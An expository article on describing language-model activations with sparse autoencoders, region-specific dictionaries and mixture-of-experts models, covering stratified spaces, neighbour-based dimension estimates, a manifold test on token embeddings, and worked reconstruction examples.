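# Stratified mixture models and region-specific dictionaries for language-model embeddings

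## Activations, sparse dictionaries and mixtures of experts

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers (vectors) and computes with them. Stratified mixture models and region-specific dictionaries are statistical tools for describing those vectors. Both are based on the guess that the vectors gather in regions instead of filling their space evenly, so a short description for each region may fit better than one long description for everything. The alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites every vector as a sum of a few directions from one shared list. SAEs have been a standard tool since about 2023 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

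### Three kinds of vector

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table, called the token-table embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

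An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still commonly used in experiments, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Many papers confusingly call any vector in the residual stream an "embedding", though Elhage and colleagues avoid this.

The differences matter because the studies do not all cover the same kind of vector. A token-table embedding is fixed, so "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about loans, and the table holds only one vector per token. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) examines these tables in four open models.

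An activation in a later layer depends on the preceding text, and this dependence begins within the first few layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama2-7B joins the fragments of an English word and placed the process in layer 1. Attention, which moves information between tokens, carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one. The MLP, the other part of the layer, then merges that signal with the last fragment's own vector.

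*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages of processing across a model's layers: assembling words, building features of the context, turning those features into candidate next tokens, and sharpening the final choice. On that account, a last-layer vector mostly represents what comes next, while a mid-layer vector mostly represents the content of the text so far. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks in *Layer by Layer* and found that intermediate layers often give more useful vectors than the last.

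*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from about one third and two thirds of the way up two models. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses mainly layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where its authors expect rich features that the model has not yet specialised for prediction. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) uses the last hidden layer and calls its vectors embeddings. A finding about the shape of the point cloud at one of these layers need not hold at another.

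### Dictionary learning and the TopK autoencoder

Dictionary learning is older than language models. It writes each data vector x as

x ≈ Dγ

where the columns of the matrix D are the atoms and γ, the code, lists one weight per atom, nearly all of them zero. If x has d entries and the dictionary has M atoms, then D has d rows and M columns, and Dγ is the first weight times the first atom, plus the second weight times the second atom, and so on. In the short history that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding with more atoms than dimensions in 1993, and Olshausen and Field proposed learning the atoms from data in 1996.

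For language models, M is usually much larger than d. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses 8 and 32 times as many atoms as dimensions. The reason for using so many atoms is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction. This works because only a few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, a good dictionary has one atom per concept, and γ records which concepts are present and how strongly. Sparsity also narrows the choice of codes, since with more atoms than dimensions there are typically infinitely many codes that reproduce x exactly.

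Principal component analysis (PCA) is a related but non-sparse method. It finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and the first r give the smallest squared error of any r directions. It has at most d directions, and a typical vector has some component along every one.

Finding the best sparse code for a given x means searching through combinations of atoms, which is slow when there are billions of activations. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication. In the TopK version that Gao and colleagues scaled up, the encoder and decoder are

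z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each row of W_enc produces a score for one atom. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the atoms, so W_dec corresponds to D and z to γ. The offset b_pre is learned and lies near the middle of the data. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b_pre to reduce the loss, which is just the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

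Earlier SAEs kept every positive score and penalized the sum of the scores, which pulled all of them towards zero, including the ones that should have been large. TopK needs no penalty and lets the experimenter set the sparsity directly, but it gives every token exactly k atoms, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. This constraint is awkward if activations lie on strata, pieces of space with different dimensions, because a token on a piece with three directions of variation would get as many atoms as a token on a piece with thirty.

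A small case shows the arithmetic. Take d = 3, M = 4 and k = 2, with offset b_pre = (10, 0, 0) and atoms

- a₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- a₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- a₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- a₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Let the rows of W_enc equal the atoms, as Gao and colleagues initialize them. Subtracting the offset b_pre from the activation x = (12, 4, 6) leaves (2, 4, 6), and the four scores are 2, 4, 6 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. TopK keeps a₃ with weight 6 and a₄ with weight 4.4. The decoder returns 6a₃ + 4.4a₄ + b_pre = (12.64, 3.52, 6). The error is (−0.64, 0.48, 0), with squared length 0.64.

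Using more atoms can increase the error. With k = 3 and the same weights, a₂ would be included with weight 4, the second entry would rise to 7.52, and the squared error would rise to 12.8, because a₂ and a₄ overlap and the encoder counts the overlap twice. The encoder learns to avoid this during training, but only for values of k near the one used in training. Gao and colleagues found that raising k well above its training value substantially increases the error of real SAEs.

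### Measuring a reconstruction

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls this ratio the "fraction of variance unexplained". One minus the ratio is the fraction of variance explained.

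He et al. use a different denominator, the squared length of x, without subtracting a mean. Suppose the mean in the worked case is (10, 0, 0). Dividing by the squared distance from the mean, 56, gives 98.9% explained. Dividing by the squared length of x, 196, gives 99.7%. The unexplained share is 3.5 times smaller for the same reconstruction, so percentages from two papers may not be comparable.

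Loss recovered asks whether the language model can still do its job with the reconstruction in place of the original. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same text and records how badly it predicts the next token (the cross-entropy loss): once untouched (H_orig), once with x̂ in place of x (H*), and once with zeros in place of x (H₀). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a standard set of tests for SAEs, define the score as

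(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no damage, and 0 means it is no better than replacing the activations with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million atoms, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Gemma Scope* mainly uses the increase in loss, which does not depend on the zeroing baseline.

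Scores on residual-stream activations also cluster near the maximum. For an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Mudide and colleagues report 98.9% of variance explained and 99.4% of loss recovered. Another method could improve on these scores by only about one percentage point, so a difference of a few tenths of a point can be a large share of the possible gain.

L0 is the number of atoms active for one activation, usually averaged over many. For a TopK SAE it is k. Reconstruction error means little without L0. PCA with all its components, which Karvonen and colleagues include as a baseline, reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is about d. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could also reconstruct perfectly, by putting an atom at every possible point, but we would learn nothing from it. Region-based methods are somewhat closer to this second case,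 since the choice of region already specifies roughly where the activation is. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing methods at several values of L0 between 20 and 200.

None of this touches on whether the atoms mean anything to a person. Automated interpretability scoring tries to measure that by having a second language model do the reading. The procedure in *SAEBench* goes as follows for each of 1,000 atoms:

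1. Collect passages on which the atom is active, with the activating tokens highlighted.
2. Ask a language model to write a short description of what those passages have in common.
3. Assemble 14 fresh passages without highlighting: 10 at random, 2 on which the atom is most active, and 2 drawn with a preference for stronger activity.
4. Give a language model the description and ask which of the 14 activate the atom. The share of correct answers is the score.

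If none of the ten random passages activates the atom, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14, or 71%. By comparison, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average of 0.839 for a widely used Gemma Scope SAE. Chanin scored this SAE five times with different random seeds and concluded that single-run differences below about 0.016 are not reliable.

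There are deeper doubts about what the score measures. Gao and colleagues describe an atom active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the overly broad description "stop" scored well under an earlier scheme. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title, which is troubling because a network that has learned nothing should not yield atoms that look as meaningful as a trained network's.

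MSE is far steadier, and it separated SAEs more cleanly than any other measure in Chanin's audit. But Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that gains on the usual proxy measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. So MSE is the best measure for telling two methods apart, but not for judging which is more useful. The same problem affects claims for region-specific dictionaries.

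### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts splits a job among several sub-models. Each expert e computes its own output f_e(x), a gate assigns it a weight w_e that depends on the input, and the result is the weighted sum

y = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_E f_E(x)

with no weight negative and all E weights adding up to one. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 blend two experts equally; weights of 1 and 0 hand the input to the first alone.

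Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues took the weighted sum from earlier work, although they are usually credited with this design. Much of their 1991 paper, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, argues against training experts on the error of this sum. Suppose the target is 1, two experts output 0 and 2, and the gate weights them equally. The weighted sum is correct, so the error is zero and training leaves both experts unchanged, although each is wrong on its own. Under this kind of training, each expert learns to correct the error left by the others, and many experts contribute to every case.

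To fix this, they treated the gate's weights as the probabilities of picking each expert, and averaged the experts' squared errors using those probabilities. In the same example, the error is now 1, and it falls only if an expert learns to produce the whole answer itself. The loss they finally trained with treats each expert's output as the centre of one Gaussian distribution in a mixture, so the method was linked to statistical mixture models from the start. On a small vowel-recognition task, some experts specialised in one pair of similar vowels and some in the other. Only two or three experts stayed in use in models that had four or eight.

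Putting a dictionary inside each expert joins the two ideas:

x ≈ w₁D₁γ₁ + w₂D₂γ₂ + … + w_E D_E γ_E

With a single expert, this is ordinary dictionary learning. If there are several experts and the gate gives all the weight to one of them for each activation, each region of activation space has its own dictionary, and the design of the gate determines where the regions are.

Researchers have become interested in combining sparse dictionaries with mixtures of experts for two different reasons. Gao and colleagues wanted to reduce the compute needed to train very large autoencoders. Shafran and colleagues' reason is geometric. They argue that a concept with a curved or many-dimensional shape is spread over many atoms of a shared dictionary, with nothing to show that those atoms belong together. However, an atom in a dictionary shared by all regions can be used wherever its concept occurs, whereas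 separate dictionaries for each region may each have to learn their own copy.

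## What a stratum is and how strata are found in data

To call the regions of a cloud of activations strata is to claim that the cloud consists of smooth pieces, some of which differ in dimension. This is a stronger claim than saying that the cloud can be divided into regions, which is true of any cloud. The idea comes from topology, the study of the properties of shapes that don't change under bending and stretching.

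### Manifolds and stratified spaces

A manifold of dimension d is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that one can bend and stretch, without tearing or gluing, into a patch of flat d-dimensional space. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, since any short arc of it straightens into a line segment, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. A figure-eight is not a manifold, because bending and stretching cannot turn the four arms that meet at its crossing into a line segment. A smooth manifold also has no corners or kinks.

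Many researchers assume the manifold hypothesis, which states that images, text and other high-dimensional data lie on or near one manifold of much lower dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) calls the dimension of that manifold the intrinsic dimension.

A stratified space is more permissive. The standard definition, as Bendich, Wang and Mukherjee (2018), in *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference*, give it, takes a space X of dimension d and a nested sequence of closed subsets

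X = X_d ⊇ X_{d−1} ⊇ … ⊇ X_0 ⊇ X_{−1} = ∅

The i-dimensional stratum is the difference S_i = X_i − X_{i−1}, and it must be a manifold of dimension i, or empty. For the figure-eight, X_1 is the whole curve and X_0 is the crossing point. So S_1 is the curve without its crossing point, or two open loops, and S_0 is the crossing point. Both are manifolds, although the whole curve is not. Bendich and colleagues call the connected parts of a stratum its pieces, so S_1 has two pieces here. Other authors often call each piece a stratum.

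The definition usually includes a condition on how the pieces meet. In a book with three pages joined at a spine, the pages (without their outer edges) form S_2 and the spine forms S_1. Near any point of the spine, the book looks like a short segment of spine multiplied by the Y shape that the three pages make in cross-section. In general, each point in S_i must have a small neighbourhood that matches the product of an i-dimensional ball and a cone, which joins every point of some smaller stratified space L to a single tip. On the spine, L is three separate points and the cone is the Y. L is therefore the same all along a piece. If a fourth page began halfway along the spine, the point where it began would look different from the rest of the spine and would have to go into S_0.

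Li and Sarwate's printed definition differs from this one. It requires each nested set to be a smooth manifold, while the standard definition requires this only of the differences between successive sets. Since the largest nested set is X, the whole space would have to be a manifold, and the figure-eight would not qualify. They also use "stratum" for the closure of a set (the set plus its boundary points), so the crossing would belong to the stratum of the loops as well as to its own. This is probably a slip of notation, because their remaining condition, that the added boundary points lie in sets of lower dimension, makes sense if the sets are the differences. Their experiments do not depend on this definition.

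Work on data often uses a looser definition. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) defines a stratified space as a union of whole manifolds, which may cross and may differ in dimension. The crossing points are singular but do not form a separate stratum. For a finite sample, the two definitions are nearly equivalent because a sampled point has zero probability of falling exactly on a crossing.

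### Three cases that separate strata from clusters

Strata are easy to confuse with clusters, subspaces and mixture components. A cluster is a group of points with a gap around it. A subspace is a flat set, such as a line or a plane. A mixture component is one term in a probability model of the data, such as one Gaussian, and the modeller usually decides how many there are.

When a line pierces a plane, the strata are the plane without the crossing point (dimension 2), the line without the crossing point (dimension 1), and the crossing point itself (dimension 0). (Bendich and colleagues note that, strictly, the definition above needs a slight adjustment, because it requires every stratum to lie in the closure of the top one and the line does not lie in the plane.) A clustering method that separates clusters by gaps will find only one, since the two shapes touch. A method that fits subspaces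 will find two and come close to the strata, but only because both shapes are flat. A mixture of one broad, flat Gaussian and one long, thin one would also fit well, though it could not determine which component a point near the crossing came from.

Two separate round clouds of points in three-dimensional space are two clusters, and a Gaussian mixture would give each its own component. But both clouds are three-dimensional, so they belong to the same stratum, S_3. A model with two regions may describe them very well, but the gap between them is enough to explain that, without any change in dimension.

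A mixture of flat components can approximate a single curved surface with flat patches, like the tiles on a mirror ball. Each patch lies in its own plane, so the mixture needs one component per patch. The surface is still one manifold with one stratum. The modeller chooses where the patches meet, and shifting those edges slightly would not change the surface.

Points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 show how much such patches can reduce error. The best single straight line leaves a mean squared error of 0.5. Cutting the circle into four equal arcs and fitting a line to each lowers the error to 0.008, and using eight arcs lowers it to 0.0005. Each point gets one coordinate along one line in every version, so the gain comes entirely from following the curve. Local dictionaries could therefore beat a single dictionary by a wide margin even on data with no strata of different dimension.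 Of the three cases, only the line and the plane need strata of different dimension.

### Counting neighbours

To find strata in a sample, one needs some way to read off the dimension around each point. Counting neighbours is the most common. On a line, doubling the radius of a ball doubles the number of points inside it; on a plane, it quadruples the number. Around a point on an m-dimensional manifold, the expected count within radius R is

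ρ V(m) R^m

where ρ is the local density of points and V(m) is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. New neighbours therefore appear at a rate of ρ V(m) m R^(m−1) per unit of radius as the ball grows. If the points fall independently and the density is constant inside the ball, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual law for the number of independent random events.

Levina and Bickel used this model in 2004 to estimate dimension from distances. If R_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the most likely dimension is

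m = 1 / [average of log(R_k / R_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1]

If k = 4 and the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on an evenly spaced line, the three logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29. Their average is 0.79, so m is 1.27. In a plane the distances would grow as the square root of the count, which halves every logarithm and doubles the estimate to 2.53. Four neighbours are too few for a good estimate, but with 30 the same calculation gives 1.06 for the line and 2.12 for the plane.

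Averaging these local estimates over a dataset makes sense only if there is one manifold. In 2006 Haro, Randall and Sapiro, in *Stratification Learning*, replaced the average with a mixture of Poisson models. Each of J classes has its own dimension, its own density and a mixing proportion, which is its share of the data. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose J and the number of neighbours k. Give the classes equal proportions and starting dimensions of 1, 2, and so on up to J.
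2. For each point, compute how probable its neighbour distances are under each class, multiply by the class's proportion, and divide by the total over all classes. The results are the point's responsibilities, which add up to one.
3. Set each class's proportion to its average responsibility. Re-estimate its dimension with the formula above, weighting each point's logarithms by the class's responsibility for that point, and re-estimate its density in the same way.
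4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters settle.

Suppose a class has responsibility 0.9 for a point whose own dimension estimate is 1, and 0.1 for a point whose estimate is 2. The average logarithms at those points are 1 and 0.5, so their weighted average is 0.95 and the class's dimension becomes 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Because responsibilities are fractions, a point can belong partly to two classes, which makes this a soft clustering.

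Haro and colleagues tested the method on 700 points from a line and 700 from a Swiss roll, a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. With two classes and ten neighbours, it assigned every point correctly and estimated the dimensions as 1.00 and 2.01. The Levina–Bickel average for the same data was 1.70, which matches neither shape. With three classes, the algorithm put about 2% of the data in the extra class. On images of handwritten 1s and 2s, it put 93% of the 1s in a class of dimension 8.5 and all the 2s in a class of dimension 12.8.

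This model uses only the distances from a point to its neighbours, whereas a Gaussian mixture uses the point's position. Two equally dense lines therefore belong to the same class even if they are at opposite ends of the space. The model separates a dense line from a sparse one, as it did in another of the 2006 experiments. So a class is a set of points with the same dimension and density, and it can be larger or smaller than a piece of a stratum.

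### Noise and crossings

Noise is a serious problem for dimension estimates based on neighbour counts, because it pushes points off the manifold in every direction. When Haro and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the line and the Swiss roll, the line's estimated dimension was 3.02, higher than the roll's 2.38. These estimates were useless, although the classes still separated the shapes with about 98% accuracy or better.

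Haro, Randall and Sapiro (2008), in *Translated Poisson Mixture Model for Stratification Learning*, put the noise into the model. They suppose that noise shifts each true distance r at random to an observed distance s, with probability density f(s|r). A known theorem says that randomly shifting the points of a Poisson process, each independently of the others, produces another Poisson process. Its rate is the old rate averaged over the shifts:

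μ(s) = ∫ f(s|r) λ(r) dr

The rest of the algorithm is therefore unchanged. The new method replaces each logarithm in the dimension formula with its average over the true distances that could plausibly have produced the observed one. On a noisy plane and a noisy spiral, the older method estimated dimensions of 2.47 and 1.51, and the new one estimated 1.86 and 1.35. The new estimates are closer to the true dimensions of 2 and 1, though the spiral's is still about a third too high. The user has to supply the noise level. For real data, the authors set it by hand as a fraction of the average distance to the nearest neighbour.

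The model assumes constant density within a class, so it can split a single manifold of uneven density into several classes, all with the same dimension. That could well happen with activations, since some kinds of text are much more common than others. The method also makes mistakes where manifolds cross, because a point near the crossing has neighbours from both shapes. Even without noise, it assigned 21 of the spiral's 300 points to the plane. Using more neighbours makes the estimates more stable but widens the region where these mistakes occur.

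Bendich and colleagues find crossings by comparing the shapes of neighbourhoods using homology, which counts holes. They take the part of the space inside a small ball around a point, glue together all the places where it leaves the ball, and count the independent loops. This gives one loop at an ordinary point on a curve, where two arms meet, and three at the crossing of a figure-eight, where four arms meet. They put two nearby points in the same class if these features match between each point's ball and the overlap of the two balls. Points further apart are in the same class if a chain of matching pairs connects them. Since a sample is only a set of dots, they gradually thicken the dots and keep features that persist over a range of thicknesses.

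The answer depends on the radius of the ball, since a point near a crossing looks like part of the crossing in a large ball but like an ordinary point in a small one. Two points in the same piece always have matching local homology, but points in different pieces can match too, so the method can show that two points belong to different pieces but not that they belong to the same one. Bendich and colleagues prove bounds on the sample size the method needs and apply it to simulated data.

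Crossings also complicate the newest methods. Martinez and colleagues train generative models, which can produce new samples as well as label existing ones, and their proofs have to account for a quantity called the reach. The reach of a shape is the largest distance such that every point closer to the shape than that has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Sharp bends make the reach small, and crossings make it zero. Most theory about learning manifolds assumes a positive reach, so Martinez and colleagues handle the area around crossings separately.

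### Dimension estimates inside language models

The examples so far have dimensions of 1, 2 or perhaps 13. Schulte and Rügamer tested the Levina–Bickel estimator and a closely related one on artificial manifolds of much higher dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension rose. The Poisson mixtures use the Levina–Bickel formula, so they presumably underestimate high dimensions too.

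A constant bias would still allow comparisons between estimates, but Schulte and Rügamer give a reason to distrust those too. They took 10,000 prompts, recorded the last token's activation at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and estimated the dimension at each layer. In all three models the estimate rose through the early layers, which the true intrinsic dimension cannot do. A map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot have an output of higher dimension than its input, and they argue that the layers of almost all neural networks are maps of this kind. They prove the same result for a union of separate manifolds.

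As activations move through the early layers, they spread apart, and near and far neighbours recede by similar amounts. The ratios R_k / R_j therefore shrink towards 1 and their logarithms towards 0, which raises the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

Their theorem compares layers, so a comparison between two regions of the same layer could still be valid. But the theorem suggests that any difference between the regions may arise because one spreads its variance over more directions than the other, even though both have the same dimension. In that case, a low-rank description of each region could still be useful, but the regions would not be strata.

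### A test on token embeddings

The best-known evidence against a single manifold in language models comes from token-table embeddings. Robinson, Dey and Sweet estimated dimension and curvature in the tables of GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B in *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024). They concluded that the tokens form a stratified manifold, but did not test this formally. Robinson and colleagues introduced a test in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (NeurIPS 2025) and added Pythia-6.9B to the models studied.

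The null hypothesis is that the tokens are sampled from a smooth manifold whose reach is at least some chosen value, so it does not bend too sharply. For each token, the test counts the other tokens within radius r and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold, the plot should be a straight line for radii below the reach, with a slope equal to the dimension. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, for example, the slope is about 53. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level.

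A second null hypothesis allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, but not to rise. For example, a long, narrow strip looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues call the general version of such a space a fibre bundle. A significant rise in slope rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis as well. The test checks for rises at smaller and at larger radii, and the last column of the table combines the results.

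| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Rejections expected by chance at 0.001 | Fibre-bundle rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

The chance column shows how many tokens a test would reject if the null hypothesis were true for all of them. At the 0.001 level, that is about 50 of 50,257 tokens. The caption to the published results states that the p-values account for multiple testing, but it names no correction. If the individual p-values are uncorrected, the number of manifold rejections is barely higher than chance would produce, except perhaps in GPT-2.

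The smallest p-values are harder to dismiss. Across the four models, 18 tokens have p-values below 0.00001, when fewer than two would be expected by chance. Seven tokens, with at least one in each model, remain significant at an overall level of 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, a strict method that divides the significance level by the number of tests. So if the p-values are accurate that far into the tail, every model has at least one token with an odd neighbourhood. In principle, one is enough to show that a model's embeddings don't form a manifold, since a manifold has to look flat around every point. But the evidence is much stronger for these seven tokens than for all 195.

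Robinson and colleagues also argue from the local dimension, which varies greatly from token to token, whereas a manifold has the same dimension throughout. In GPT-2 at small radii, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and a quarter have 531 or more. Estimates this high are doubtful. In Llemma-7B, the median and both quartiles are 4,096, exactly the length of the vectors, which looks like a ceiling in the method. In a space of that dimension, doubling the radius would multiply the number of tokens within it by 2 to the power 4,096, and a table of 32,016 tokens cannot show such growth.

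The irregular tokens show some patterns. In GPT-2 many can only begin a word, and in Pythia nearly all are fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own. Some tokens that fail the fibre bundle test, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either nouns or verbs. This fits an earlier suggestion that words with several meanings sit at singular points, though the paper does not check whether such words are over-represented. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so irregularity must depend on training as well as language.

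A rejection means that the count around a token does not grow as it should on a gently curved manifold. The cause could be a singular point or a smooth manifold with sharper bends than the test assumes. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. Reach is difficult to estimate, and they chose it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Uneven density could also cause a rejection. If a token lies in a sparse area beside a crowded one, the count rises sharply once the ball reaches the crowded area, even if both areas lie in the same flat plane.

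Even a real singularity would not establish a stratification. That would require dividing the tokens into pieces, then showing that the dimension is constant within each piece and that the pieces meet in the regular way specified in the definition. The test does none of this, and Robinson and colleagues say explicitly that rejecting the null hypothesis does not let them infer an alternative. A more basic difficulty is that a vocabulary is finite and, as Schulte and Rügamer point out, a finite set of points has dimension zero. Any claim about the dimension or strata of a token table is therefore about an imagined continuous space from which the tokens are a sample.

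The link from token tables to activations is theoretical. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any transformer will carry singularities in the token space through to its output. Two of the conditions are that the number of output tokens is greater than 2wd/ℓ and no greater than w, where w is the context length, d is the dimension of a manifold that contains the tokens, and ℓ is the number of coordinates in each vector. With the median small-radius dimensions, the minimum for Mistral-7B is 97 output tokens and the limit is 4,096, so both conditions can be met. For GPT-2 the minimum is 1,038 and the limit is 1,024, so they can't both be met, although they could be with the much lower dimensions measured at larger radii. Because the theorem covers almost all transformers rather than all of them, a particular trained model could still be an exception. Direct evidence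 of strata in activations has to come from studies of activations, such as Li and Sarwate's work on last-layer vectors.

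## One shared dictionary or one dictionary per region

If activations lie near separate pieces of low dimension, it makes sense to identify the piece first and then describe the position within it. A local model does this in two steps. A gate chooses a region k for the activation x, and the model then writes

x ≈ μ_k + D_kγ

where μ_k is the region's centroid, the columns of D_k are the atoms of its local dictionary, and γ lists their weights. (Here k numbers the regions, so s will stand for the number of active atoms.) A sparse autoencoder has one offset and one dictionary for every activation. This looks like a bigger difference than it is.

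### One large dictionary with restricted combinations

Suppose there are K regions, each with a centroid and r atoms. Placing all these vectors side by side gives one large dictionary with K(1 + r) columns:

A = [μ_1 D_1 μ_2 D_2 … μ_K D_K]

The local model is now x ≈ Ab. The code b contains a 1 for the chosen centroid, the weights γ for that region's atoms, and zeros elsewhere.

For example, let region 1 have centroid (10, 0) and the single atom (0, 1), and let region 2 have centroid (0, 10) and the single atom (1, 0). The activation (10, 3) lies in region 1 and has the code (1, 3, 0, 0). An ordinary dictionary with the same four columns could also represent it with the code (0, 3, 0, 10), which the local model does not allow because that code uses no centroid and combines atoms from both regions.

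Both approaches add up weighted atoms, and once the active atoms are known, both are linear apart from a fixed offset. They differ in which atoms may be active together. *Solving Inverse Problems with Piecewise Linear Estimators* (2010) describes Gaussian mixtures for image patches in these terms. K PCA bases of N atoms each form one dictionary of KN atoms, and the method uses exactly one basis per patch. Shafran and colleagues also stack their regional dictionaries into one, but they weight each region by its responsibility instead of selecting a single region, so an activation between two regions gets a weighted average of the two regions' descriptions.

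Restricting each code to one region's columns leaves far fewer choices. The smallest models that Shafran and colleagues trained have 1,000 regions with ten axes each, so A has 11,000 columns. Specifying one of 1,000 regions takes about 10 bits, whereas specifying any 11 of 11,000 columns takes about 122 bits. With the same columns and the best possible codes, the unrestricted dictionary's error is never larger than the local model's, and the local model can match it only if the activations are actually organized by region.

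A smaller difference is that a local model always gives the centroid weight 1, which ties each region to a location in activation space. In a TopK autoencoder, doubling an activation's displacement from the offset doubles all its scores, so the same atoms stay active. In a local model, the same change would usually move the activation into another region.

### The regions inside a sparse autoencoder

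SAEs have regions too, although nobody designs them. In the worked TopK example, with offset b_pre = (10, 0, 0), the activation (12, 4, 6) switched on a₃ = (0, 0, 1) and a₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A small change to the activation leaves the same two atoms active. As long as they are, the output is

x̂ = b_pre + [a₃·(x − b_pre)] a₃ + [a₄·(x − b_pre)] a₄

which is an affine map of x, meaning a linear map plus a constant. If the third entry of x drops below 4, a₂ = (0, 1, 0) replaces a₃ and a different affine map takes over. Four atoms taken two at a time allow up to six such maps.

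*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE is affine on every set of activations that share the same active atoms, whether it keeps the s largest scores, every positive score, or every score above some threshold. It is therefore piecewise affine, like a local model.

The pieces don't necessarily meet at their boundaries. In the example, the squared error jumps from 0.64 to 28.8 as the third entry passes 4, because a₃ drops out while its weight is still large. Training should make such jumps smaller, but a TopK SAE can still have them. An SAE that keeps every positive score has no such jumps, because each atom's weight falls to zero before the atom switches off.

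Budd and colleagues also work out the shape of the TopK regions. Let w_i be the encoder row for atom i and b_i its bias, so that the atom's score is w_i·x + b_i. Setting α_i = 2b_i + ‖w_i‖² gives

‖x − w_i‖² − α_i = ‖x‖² − 2 × (score of atom i)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every atom, so the highest-scoring atoms are those whose encoder rows are nearest to x after an adjustment α_i, which allows some rows to be selected at greater distances than others. Each region is the set of points with the same s nearest rows under this adjusted distance, and together the regions form a power diagram.

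An SAE with 32,768 atoms, 64 of them active, could have about 10^200 regions, one for each possible set of active atoms, though the vast majority of these sets never occur. The regions cannot be placed freely, because they all depend on the same 32,768 encoder rows. With s = 2, for example, each region is generated by the midpoint of two rows. Four rows have six midpoints, which always form three pairs with the same centre, whereas the centroids of a local model with six regions can be anywhere.

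(Budd and colleagues illustrate this limit with a regular hexagon, whose corners they say cannot be the midpoints of four points. In fact an equilateral triangle and its centre produce exactly that hexagon. Six points chosen at random would still be out of reach, so the limit is real.)

### The best map for each region

What would the best piecewise affine model look like if it did not have to share atoms? Budd and colleagues give each region its own affine map, which can have any rank (the number of independent directions in which the output can vary). They minimise the squared error plus a charge of λ for every direction used by every activation. For a given division into regions, the theorem says that the best map in each region has three parts:

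1. The centroid is the mean of the region's activations.
2. The directions are the leading principal components of those activations.
3. The rank is the number of components whose variance exceeds λ.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and one region has variances of 5, 2 and 0.3 along its principal components. The model keeps two directions there and leaves an average squared error of 0.3. In a region with variances of 4, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps one direction and leaves the same error.

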